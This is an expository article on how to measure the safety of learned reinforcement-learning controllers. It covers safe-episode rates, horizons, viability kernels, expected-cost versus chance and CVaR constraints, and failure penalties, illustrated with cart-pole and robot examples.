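# Measuring how often learned controllers stay safe: episodes, constraints and starting states

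## What the fraction of safe episodes measures

A controller is the part of a machine that sets what the motors do next, many times a second. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, using equations of the machine's motion. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is instead trained on data or by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Inspecting the numbers in the network rarely shows whether it will keep a robot from falling over or hitting someone, so the common test is to run the controller many times and count the runs in which nothing unsafe happens.

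The fraction of safe episodes can be 99% or 37% for the same controller, depending on how long each episode lasts. It can also change with the states the episodes start from.

### A cart and a pole

The usual teaching example is a pole standing on a cart that moves along a track. The pole turns on a joint without a motor, so the only way to keep it upright is to push the cart. Gymnasium, a software library of test problems, includes a simulated version called *Cart Pole*, which illustrates nearly every concept that needs defining.

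The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the rate at which that angle changes. The *action* is a push of fixed force to the left or right. At each time step, the *policy*, the field's word for the controller, maps the current state to an action, and the physics determines the next state. The *reward* is a score the designer assigns to each step, here +1 until the episode ends. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to make it large.

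One run is an *episode*, or rollout. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or when the run reaches its *horizon*, T, of 500 steps. Each of the four state numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so every episode begins with the pole nearly upright and nearly still. The distribution of these starting values is the *initial-state distribution*, ρ. It can cover more than the machine itself. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The software rearranges the obstacles at random before each episode, and their layout is part of the starting state.

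The *safe set* contains the states in which the system has to stay. For the cart and pole, the natural choice is every state with the angle within 12 degrees and the position within 2.4 units. *Cost* is a non-negative number assigned to unsafe steps. By default, Safety Gym assigns 1 to a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 to any other step. People choose these limits, so they vary between tasks. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, another cart with a pole, has its limit at 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) and a default horizon of 1,000 steps. A pole that swings to 11.8 degrees and recovers would fail there, even though it stays within the 12-degree limit.

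### The strict rate and the within-budget rate

Write S for the safe set and s₀, s₁, …, s_T for the states of one episode. The strict safety rate is the probability that all of them are safe:

P(s₀ ∈ S, s₁ ∈ S, …, s_T ∈ S).

An episode counts as unsafe if even one step violates a constraint. The probability of a safe episode accounts for all sources of randomness together. In the version of this criterion in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these sources are the disturbances during the episode and any randomness in the starting state.

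In some papers, "safe with probability 99%" applies to each step separately, which is a weaker condition than safety over the whole episode. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, define safety over the whole trajectory, as above, and point out that this is stricter than the step-by-step condition. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) use the step-by-step form for the probabilistic constraint in their review, *Safe Learning in Robotics*. If every episode of 1,000 steps contains exactly one violation, at a random step, then any given step is safe with probability 99.9%, but the strict safety rate is zero.

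The within-budget rate, P(C ≤ d), is the probability that an episode's total cost, C, is at most a fixed budget, d. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that if every unsafe state carries a positive cost, an episode's total is zero exactly when no state in it breaks the rule. The strict rate is then the within-budget rate with d = 0, and raising d never lowers the rate.

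How much slack a budget allows depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, called a 1,000-step episode safe when its total cost stayed within a budget of 25. They ran single policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, 100% of episodes were safe. On Walker2d, a walking robot with a speed limit, 99.5% were, and on PointButton1, where a small robot has to press buttons among hazards, 7% were. A walker that breaks the speed limit on 25 steps still counts as safe, so 99.5% is only an upper bound on that policy's strict rate in the same test. On HalfCheetah the distinction hardly matters, because the same method's average cost was zero.

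Both rates also differ from the expected-cost constraint, the field's standard requirement, which limits only the average of C.

We can estimate either rate by running n episodes, each starting from a fresh draw of ρ. If k of them pass, the estimate is k/n. *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter, does this for an aircraft that must climb or descend to avoid an oncoming one. Each simulated encounter scores 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the average score estimates the collision probability. Under the best policy, three encounters in 10,000 ended in collision, which gives an estimated collision probability of 0.0003, or a strict safety rate of 99.97%.

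### The safety function of a policy

A count of this kind pools episodes that began in different places. To take them apart again, let f(s) be the probability that an episode is safe when it starts from state s. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with the complement, φ(s), the probability of at least one violation on the way from s, so f(s) = 1 − φ(s). The overall rate is the average of f over the starting states, each weighted by how often it occurs:

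overall rate = Σ ρ(s) f(s),

with an integral in place of the sum when the states form a continuum.

Very different policies can have the same average. A policy that stays safe with probability f(s) = 0.9 from every start has a rate of 90%, and so does one with f(s) = 1 at nine tenths of the starts and f(s) = 0 at the rest. The first policy fails by chance, so a second attempt from the same start would probably succeed. The second always fails from the same starts, so its rate would change if the starting distribution ρ gave those starts more or less weight.

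When a model of the system is available and there are few enough states, the probability of staying safe can be computed without sampling. Let f_k(s) be the probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. It is 0 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise f₀(s) = 1, and f_k(s) is the average of f_{k−1} over the states that can come next under the policy, weighted by their probabilities. Computing f₀, then f₁, and so on gives f for the whole horizon. *Policy Validation* applies the same kind of calculation to the aircraft and maps the collision risk for each starting height, climb rate and time to the encounter. The best policy is quite safe if more than 20 seconds remain. A simple rule based on fixed thresholds is much riskier in those states, partly because it ignores how fast the aircraft is already climbing.

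If the system and the policy are both deterministic, each start leads to one trajectory, so f(s) is either 0 or 1. The overall rate is then the probability that a start drawn from ρ has f(s) = 1. Ganai and colleagues call those starts the policy's feasible set. A state can be in the safe set but outside the feasible set if it violates no constraint itself but the policy will later lead to a violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) traces such cases to limited actuation, meaning limits on how hard the motors can push, and to the long-run behaviour of the policy and machine together.

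### Starts that no controller can save

No policy could have prevented some of those failures. If the pole is at 11 degrees and falling fast, the state is still safe, but no push is strong enough to catch the pole before it passes 12 degrees. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one controller could avoid failure for all time. From any other state, every controller fails within finite time. The aircraft also has states outside the kernel. When the encounter is only moments away, even the best policy cannot prevent a collision, because the aircraft cannot accelerate quickly enough.

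Starts outside the viability kernel limit the strict rate. If 4% of the starts drawn from ρ lie outside the kernel, and the horizon is long enough for those failures to happen, no policy can score above 96%. A measured rate of 95% is then close to the best possible. If all the starts lie inside the kernel, the same 95% means that the policy fails from one start in twenty where a better policy would have stayed safe. The percentage alone does not distinguish these cases, and for most robots nobody knows the kernel exactly.

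Random disturbances make the boundary of the kernel less clear. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, count a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe failure from states outside this set as unavoidable with high probability, but their definition implies only that every policy fails with probability above δ. With δ = 0.05, a state from which the best policy succeeds 90% of the time falls outside the kernel. The average over ρ of the best f(s) that any policy could reach is therefore the more accurate ceiling for noisy systems.

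The highest achievable rate drops further if a safe episode must also accomplish something. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports a "safe goal rate" and describes an extreme case in which forbidden areas completely block the way to the goal, so the highest achievable rate is zero. A robot that stood still in a safe spot on the same map would have a strict safety rate of 100%.

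### Why a rate needs its horizon

Suppose a policy has a constant chance p of a violation at each step, regardless of what came before. The probability of T safe steps in a row is then (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.0001, this is 99% over 100 steps, 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000 steps, though the risk per step is the same. An older version of Gymnasium's cart and pole task ends episodes after 200 steps, and the newer one after 500. This policy would score 98% on the older version and 95% on the newer.

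The fraction of safe episodes can fall to zero as episodes get longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) notes that systems under Gaussian noise, which can produce arbitrarily large disturbances, almost surely leave any bounded safe set eventually. No policy can keep such a system safe indefinitely, which is why Eisele and colleagues restrict their viability kernel to a finite horizon.

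The formula does not justify extrapolating from a short test to a long deployment, because real risk is seldom constant. Suppose a policy fails within 50 steps from 5% of its starts and never fails after that. At 500 steps its rate is 95%, the same as for the policy with constant risk. At 10,000 steps its rate is still 95%, while the constant-risk policy's rate is 37%. Logging the step at which each violation occurred would reveal this difference in risk over time, which the rate at a single horizon does not show.

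### Safety in training and safety afterwards

A policy changes as it learns by trial and error, and it makes mistakes along the way. Ray and colleagues recommend separate measures for the final policy and for training, namely whether the final policy satisfies its constraints and the average cost per step over all of training. Brunke and colleagues make the same distinction and want guarantees for both, since a robot that breaks while learning is expensive. Eisele and colleagues focus entirely on the training period. If all the training takes place in a simulator, though, thousands of crashes may do no harm, and the finished policy can still be safe.

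Violations in training are a poor guide to the finished policy, partly because learning algorithms add random actions to find out what those actions do. *Assured RL* (2020) describes an experiment in which 1,000 copies of two kinds of agent were trained to cross a grid without bumping into walls. The standard agent kept hitting walls throughout training, because one action in ten was exploratory and could be one that the agent had already learned was unsafe. The other agent permanently discarded unsafe actions, and its count of violations levelled off. Training records can also mislead about performance. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, Tetteh and Fleming logged a return of 2,715 partway through training, but the final policy scored −628 when they tested it without random actions.

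From here on, a safety rate means the rate of a finished policy, with its parameters frozen and its test episodes separate from training.

### Early endings and random actions

Two details of the test affect the count, and the first is what ends an episode. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes stopping an episode as soon as the policy violates a constraint, arguing that an ideal policy never would. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit for this research, includes two algorithms of this type. Stopping at the first violation doesn't change the strict rate, since the episode has already failed, but it makes the within-budget rate useless. If each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget, no episode's total can exceed 1, so a policy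 that violates the constraint in every episode has a within-budget rate of 100% for any budget of 1 or more.

Episodes that end early for reasons unrelated to the safety rule can make both rates look better. Suppose a walking robot's episode stops when it falls, and the cost covers only speeding. A robot that falls after 50 steps has had 50 chances to speed instead of 1,000, and if it didn't speed in those steps, its episode counts as safe. Papers should therefore report episode lengths alongside the rate.

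The second detail is how the policy picks its actions. Many learned policies output a probability distribution over actions, which the algorithm samples from during training. In a test, the experimenter can keep sampling or can always take the mean or the most likely action, as Tetteh and Fleming did. These are different policies with different functions f, so a measurement of one doesn't apply to the other.

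The difference may be small where the controller's design already rules out dangerous actions. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) describes a physical system whose policy only switches among controller settings that its designers built to be safe. They tested it with the best-rated setting at every step, with 10% and 30% random choices, and with entirely random choices. None of the 40 runs ended unsafely, although the average number of switches per run rose from 27 to 987 and the average return fell from −1,873 to −2,353. The standard agent in *Assured RL* had no such restriction, and its random actions repeatedly sent it into the walls.

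## Theory: average cost limits and the probability of a safe episode

Most methods for training a safe policy constrain neither the strict rate nor the within-budget rate. They limit the average cost of an episode, following Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The policy must earn as high an expected return as possible, subject to

E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the budget. The average runs over the starting states drawn from ρ and over everything random that happens afterwards.

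Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on average cost one of the most popular formulations. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy their algorithm tries during training meets the limit. That probability refers to whether the algorithm's learned model of the machine is accurate enough, not to whether an episode is safe. Because the limit applies only to the average, a policy covered by the theorem can still have single episodes far over it.

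### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is d = 25. Policy A has 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has none in 95% of its episodes and 400 in the other 5%. B's average is 0.05 × 400 = 20, the same as A's, so both policies satisfy the expected-cost constraint.

Policy A never has a clean episode, so its strict rate is 0%, while B's is 95%. A has the higher within-budget rate, at 100% compared with 95% for B. Which policy is better depends on what the cost stands for. If an unsafe step means that a motor runs slightly too hot, A is harmless and B occasionally burns out a motor. If an unsafe step means contact with a person, A touches someone in every episode.

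### Other ways to write the requirement

A chance constraint limits a probability instead of an average. It can set a minimum probability for clean episodes, P(C = 0) ≥ 1 − δ, or for episodes within budget, P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ. An almost-sure constraint sets δ = 0 in the second form, which gives P(C ≤ d) = 1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. A CVaR constraint requires CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where C is an episode's total cost and d is the limit. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints on C.

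Statewise constraints come in two forms. One limits the cost of each step with probability 1. The other applies the limit on average cost to each starting state separately: E[C | s₀ = s] ≤ d for every s.

With δ and α both set to 10%, the two policies fare as follows:

| Constraint | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | passes (20) | passes (20) |
| Chance, no violation | P(C = 0) ≥ 0.9 | fails (0%) | passes (95%) |
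| Chance, within budget | P(C ≤ 25) ≥ 0.9 | passes (100%) | passes (95%) |
| CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25 | passes (20) | fails (200) |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | passes | fails |
| Statewise, no unsafe step | c = 0 at every step | fails | fails |

B's worst 10% of episodes are the 5% that cost 400 and another 5% that cost nothing, hence the average of 200.

If B's bad episodes are spread evenly over the starting states, the average cost from each state is 20 and B meets the limit from all of them. If the bad episodes all come from the same 5% of starting states, the average cost from those states is 400 and B exceeds the limit there.

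### Which constraint guarantees which

If every episode stays within budget, the average cost over all episodes does too, and so does the average over the worst tenth. An almost-sure constraint therefore implies the expected-cost, CVaR and within-budget constraints with the same d. It does not imply a good strict rate, as policy A shows.

An expected-cost constraint only weakly limits how often episodes go over budget. By Markov's inequality, when costs are non-negative, the fraction of episodes costing x or more is at most E[C]/x. An average of 20 therefore guarantees only that no more than 80% of episodes exceed 25. A policy can come close to this bound. One that costs 26 in three quarters of its episodes and nothing in the rest averages 19.5, and its within-budget rate is 25%.

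A chance constraint also does not imply an expected-cost constraint. If B's bad episodes cost 4,000 each instead of 400, 95% of its episodes still stay within budget, but its average cost rises to 200.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, not including CVaR, by asking whether one can replace another. Two constraints are interchangeable if exactly the same policies satisfy both. One constraint is a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the other, though it may reject some policies that the other allows. For example, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, which is an expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, can conservatively approximate a limit on the probability of any violation.

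### From mean cost to the strict rate

Keep the cost of 1 per unsafe step. Let q be the probability that an episode contains a violation, so that the strict rate is 1 − q. Let m be the mean number of unsafe steps in the episodes that contain at least one. Clean episodes add nothing to the average, so

E[C] = q × m.

For policy A this is 1 × 20, and for policy B it is 0.05 × 400.

A violating episode has at least one unsafe step, so m is at least 1 and q is at most E[C]. A mean cost of at most δ therefore guarantees a strict rate of at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues reach the same bound by adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, because the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most that sum. The converse is false, since Policy B has a strict rate of 95%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.05, but a mean cost of 20.

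At a typical budget of d = 25, the bound is uninformative because it is q ≤ 25, which is true of any probability. An episode of 1,000 steps has at most 1,000 unsafe steps, so q is also at least E[C]/1,000. A mean cost of 20 is therefore compatible with any strict rate from 0% to 98%.

To guarantee a strict rate of 95% this way, a designer would have to set d = 0.05. That limit is far too demanding when violations last a long time. A robot that falls and can't get up stays unsafe for the rest of the episode, so m may be in the hundreds. With m = 400, as for policy B, a mean cost of 0.05 allows a violation in only one episode in 8,000. B already has the strict rate the designer wanted, but it fails the constraint. A training method that enforced the constraint might give up a lot of return to make the policy safer than the designer required.

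Ending each episode at the first violation removes the gap, because m is then 1 and the mean cost equals q. The budget must also change, from 25 to the permitted violation probability δ. The same approach works for the within-budget rate if each episode instead has a single cost of 1 when its original total exceeds d and 0 otherwise. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this the indicator constraint. The average of this new cost is P(C > d), so in principle any algorithm for average-cost limits can handle a chance constraint.

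### The shifted cost and the effect of discounting

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound q ≤ E[C] in a slightly different form. It spreads the limit δ evenly over the T + 1 states of an episode, s₀ to s_T, by setting the penalty to 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one. If N is the number of unsafe states, the penalties in an episode add up to N − δ. Requiring their expected total to be at most zero therefore means E[N] ≤ δ, and hence q ≤ δ.

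Paternain and colleagues had already proved this result. They require the probability of being safe, averaged over the steps of the episode, to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), which is 99.98% for 500 states and δ = 0.1. An average of 90% is necessary for a strict rate of 90%, but not sufficient. To ensure that the stricter problem has a solution, they assume in their theorem that some policy has a strict rate of 99.98%, although the aim is only to find one with 90%.

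Many learning algorithms also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. Paternain and colleagues point out that a discounted sum is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to an ordinary sum over an episode of random length. With γ = 0.99, the typical length is about 100 steps. If the real episode lasts 500 steps, violations near the end barely affect the discounted sum.

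The derivation of Mestres and colleagues shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Under discounting, the constraint limits the expected discounted number of unsafe states to

δ/(T + 1) × (1 + γ + … + γᵀ).

Each unsafe state has a weight of at least γᵀ, so the expected undiscounted number is at most γ⁻ᵀ times this limit. Together these give

q ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻ᵀ)/(T + 1).

Without discounting, κ is 1, and for a fixed horizon it approaches 1 as γ does. With discounting, it can be large for long episodes. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and 10-second episodes at 50 steps per second, or 500 steps per episode. For these values κ is about 30 and the bound becomes q ≤ 3, which guarantees nothing because q can't exceed 1.

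A better proof would not fix the guarantee, because with these numbers a policy could violate the constraint only at the last step of every episode, for a strict rate of 0%, and still satisfy the discounted limit. An unsafe state at the last step counts for only 0.0066, and the discounted allowance is about 0.020. Mestres and colleagues' remedy is to divide the per-step allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ, which makes the constraint about 30 times tighter in this case. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved in practice, so the evidence for that safety has to come from counted violations, including those in their robot trials.

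### The worst tenth of episodes

CVaR is much more closely linked to the within-budget rate than the mean is. Suppose the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most d. Then at least 90% of all episodes are within budget, because if more than 10% had costs above d, every episode in the worst 10% would too, and their average would exceed d. The converse is false, since 95% of policy B's episodes are within budget but its worst 10% have an average cost of 200.

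For calculation, Tangri and Calliess use the standard formula

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α }.

The formula takes the average excess above a threshold η, divides it by α, and adds η. For policy B, the minimum is at η = 0, which gives a CVaR of 20/0.1 = 200. For policy A, it is at η = 20, where there is no excess, so the CVaR is 20.

A CVaR limit cannot replace a limit on the strict rate, because Policy A meets the CVaR limit but never has a clean episode. Lowering d to zero is too strict. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of zero, all episodes have zero cost, so the strict rate must be 100%. The gap between mean and tail cost also occurs in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming show one whose mean cost is within budget but whose worst 10% of episodes have an average cost above it.

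The standard deviation does not close this gap. Cantelli's inequality gives the best bound that uses only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²), for d above μ.

For policy B, σ² is 7,600 and the bound on the probability of exceeding the budget is 99.7%, while the true probability is 5%. Assuming instead that costs follow a bell curve can greatly understate the risk. In two of Tangri and Calliess's simulated tasks, a bell curve with the measured mean and standard deviation understated the probability of exceeding the budget by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

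### Tracking the remaining budget

A policy that must keep each episode within a cost limit needs the cost accumulated so far as an input. A driver with 2 units left before reaching the limit should take fewer risks than one with 20 left on the same stretch of road. An ordinary policy takes only the physical state as input, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, it starts at z₀ = d and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

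z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there, and the episode is within budget exactly when z never becomes negative. The method replaces the normal task reward with a large fixed penalty at every step where z is below zero. In theory, an infinite penalty guarantees that the constraint is met almost surely, provided that some policy can meet it, but the penalty used in practice is finite. On a balancing task with a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but the number rose again at penalties of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

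The same task shows a weakness of average limits. The simulation is deterministic, so episodes differ only because of their starting states. Two standard methods for expected-cost constraints met the average limit by doing the task well from some starts and keeping the cost low from others. With d = 25, a policy could meet the limit by incurring a cost of 50 from half of its starts and zero from the rest. An almost-sure limit rules that out because it applies to every start.

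When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. The removal made little difference on another pendulum task, where all episodes began from nearly the same position, so the elapsed time already indicated how much of the budget the policy had used.

A controller that tracks its remaining budget can meet a limit on the whole episode by keeping each step's cost within what is left. Wachi and colleagues use this to convert cumulative constraints into step-by-step ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, sets a stricter limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. A filter then blocks any action whose predicted cost exceeds that share. With a budget of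 25 over 1,000 steps, the first share is 0.025. This works for graded costs, such as one that rises as a car gets closer to another. But if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the filter would forbid every unsafe step until about the last 25 steps and then permit them all.

The filter also requires an acceptable alternative in every state it encounters, and there may be none outside the viability kernel. Sootla and colleagues concede that almost-sure limits can be too restrictive for some applications. If the noise is unbounded, or the system cannot be kept safe from some starting states, there may be no policy that satisfies these limits.

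### Averages for wear, probabilities for collisions

An expected-cost constraint suits harm that adds up. Running a robot 10,000 times costs about 10,000 × E[C] in electricity or worn parts, however the cost is spread over the runs. By that measure, policies A and B are equally good. Energy use is a different problem if each episode has its own limit. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a simulated walking robot has a limited battery, and each episode either exceeds the limit or doesn't. They cap the probability of exceeding it at 2%.

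Averages are also easier to optimise. A designer can train the policy on the reward r − λc with any ordinary algorithm, raising the weight λ when the mean cost is above d and lowering it when the mean cost is below. A chance constraint can't be split into steps this way. Mestres and colleagues show that an algorithm can still estimate from whole episodes how a small change in the policy would affect the probability of violation. But when they trained on this probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They used the shifted cost for their robots instead.

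Counting violations is a noisy way to guide training when they are rare. If 2% of episodes exceed the budget, a batch of 100 contains two on average, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 70% of the rate itself. A mean cost uses every episode that has any cost, which is a large advantage when small costs are common. Averages help least when failures are rare and severe, as with policy B, whose cost is either 0 or 400. Its mean cost is 400 times its violation rate, so the two estimates are equally noisy in relative terms.

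Tangri and Calliess tested how well training can enforce a 2% limit on the share of episodes that go over budget, using three simulated tasks. With a standard method using the indicator constraint, 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of episodes went over budget, averaged over the second half of training. Their own method, which enforces the more conservative Cantelli bound, reduced these figures to 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. It also earned lower returns than the standard method, with 81 against 203, 4.0 against 12.1 and 0.67 against 0.96.

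For collisions, limiting the probability that an episode has any violation is worth the difficulty, because one crash can destroy the robot or kill someone, and a long series of clean runs doesn't make up for that. An average cost mixes this probability with how long violations last. Even when training has to rely on an average, testers can still count the episodes with a violation afterwards.

A chance constraint also has a flaw, because it sets no condition on what happens in the runs that are allowed to fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate constraints to reduce the running cost, meaning the effort or time the task takes. In one test environment, unsafe runs under the standard formulation had an average running cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for safe runs. These figures and the overall average of 9.84 imply that about 42% of runs were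 unsafe, so the test allowed far more failures than would be acceptable on any real robot. The paper proposes optimising the running cost of safe runs only, so that failing early brings no benefit. With this change, the average for unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while the average for safe runs barely changed, at 16.23.

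## Theory: what a high return shows about safety

Reinforcement learning papers usually rank policies by average return, but a less safe policy can have a higher return, even though crashing tends to lose reward. Suppose a careful policy earns 90 in every episode and never fails, while a fast policy earns 100 in 95% of its episodes and crashes in the other 5%, earning nothing. The fast policy ranks first, with an average return of 95 against 90, although its strict safety rate is 95% and the careful policy's is 100%. This happens because each crash loses only the reward the fast policy would have earned in that episode.

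*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) measured return and constraint satisfaction for several algorithms. PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that only maximise return, tied for the highest return, 1.0 on a normalised scale, but satisfied the constraints only 16% and 42% of the time. Variants of the two that penalise violations both reached 83%, with returns of 0.15 and 0.61. In these results, neither measure determined the other.

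### When the reward measures survival

In Gymnasium's cart and pole task, the policy earns +1 per step until the pole or cart passes its limit, so the return is the length of the safe run. A failure before step 200 loses at least 300 of the 500 possible points. If the average return is J, the probability of such a failure is therefore at most (500 − J)/300, which is 3.3% for J = 490.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, selected six decision-tree policies for this task, each with an average return of at least 490 over 30 episodes. They then ran a verifier, a program that computes all the states a policy might reach from any permitted start. It could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27 steps. The verifier overestimates the reachable states and can run out of memory, so a missing proof does not mean that a policy fails. But König and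 colleagues also found real episodes in which two of the policies failed before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, which lowers its average return by less than 0.0001.

König and colleagues conclude that return is a poor proxy for safety. They are right if a controller must be safe from every start. But this policy's return was not misleading as a guide to the strict rate, since the policy stays safe for 200 steps from more than 99.9999% of starts.

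A high return is weaker evidence that a policy stays within a limit when the reward leaves that limit out. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) counted a cart-pole episode as unsafe if the pole leaned more than 9 degrees at any point. The task allows 12, so a pole that swings to 10 degrees and recovers still earns full reward. Even among policies with returns near 500, the share of unsafe episodes differed between training methods.

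### A bound from the failure penalty

A designer can make the return more informative by subtracting a penalty, P, when an episode fails. Let the task reward of an episode lie between 0 and R, and let q be the probability of failure. The average return J is then at most R − qP, so

q ≤ (R − J)/P.

With R = 100, P = 1,000 and J = 95, at most 0.5% of episodes fail. The same penalty reverses the ranking in the opening example. The fast policy's average falls to 95 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, while the careful policy's stays at 90. Any penalty above 100 would put the careful policy first.

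The bound holds for any policy, however it was trained, but it is tight only when the return is close to R. The careful policy never fails, yet its return of 90 guarantees only that q is at most 1%, because a policy that earns the full 100 in 99 episodes out of 100 and fails in the other could also average 90.

The bound also depends on knowing R, the maximum return, which is unknown for many tasks. If a policy could earn 150, an average of 95 allows a failure rate of up to 5.5%. If R is 100 again but the penalty is 5 instead of 1,000, the bound is 100%, which rules out no failure rate.

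Discounting has the same effect as a small penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1,000 at step 500 lowers the return by only 6.6. If R and J are still 100 and 95 but are now discounted sums, a policy could fail at step 500 in 76% of its episodes. Researchers who train with discounting can avoid this problem by reporting the undiscounted return.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars often have very small crash penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated the distance per collision at which driving scores the same as staying parked. For example, if driving earns 1 point per kilometre and a crash subtracts 100, the distance is 100 km. Even under the most cautious published function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US and still score at least as well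 as staying parked.

The paper argues that the true reward is part of the task specification and should not depend on how good the current policy is. One defence of small penalties is that a large one may teach a policy early in training not to drive at all. A designer can still train with a more lenient reward at first, as long as the true reward replaces it later.

### Penalties that make the optimal policy safe

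If the penalty for failure is large enough, the policy with the highest return never fails when failure is avoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient size for this penalty, C. In their setup, the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and the discount factor is γ. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within H steps, after which the system stays in the failed state and receives −C at every later step.

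A policy that takes a fatal action can earn at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

A policy that stays safe forever earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). Safety is therefore always the better choice if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. C must grow with H because the penalty for a later failure is discounted more.

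Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a single penalty applied at the moment of failure. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls. Without a penalty, driving off is the best choice from some starting states. For a shelf five time units long and a discount time of one unit, their formula requires a penalty above 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and above 295 if it lasts five. In theory, any larger penalty also works and doesn't change the optimal policy.

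The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only the exact target state, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded being near the target height at any speed, some states from which failure was certain also received reward, and the required penalty rose to 111. With a reward that was lower at high speed and thrust, some safe states became unattractive, and the required penalty was 136. They advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

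### Why the theorems do not cover trained policies

Both theorems apply only to exactly optimal policies in deterministic systems where doomed states lead to failure within a bounded time. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics. They call an action risky if it leads to failure with probability at least p even when the policy acts as safely as possible afterwards. They assume that every risky action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and their penalty formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p. Together, these conditions mean that no action can have a minimum risk between p and q, which is a strong assumption for a noisy system.

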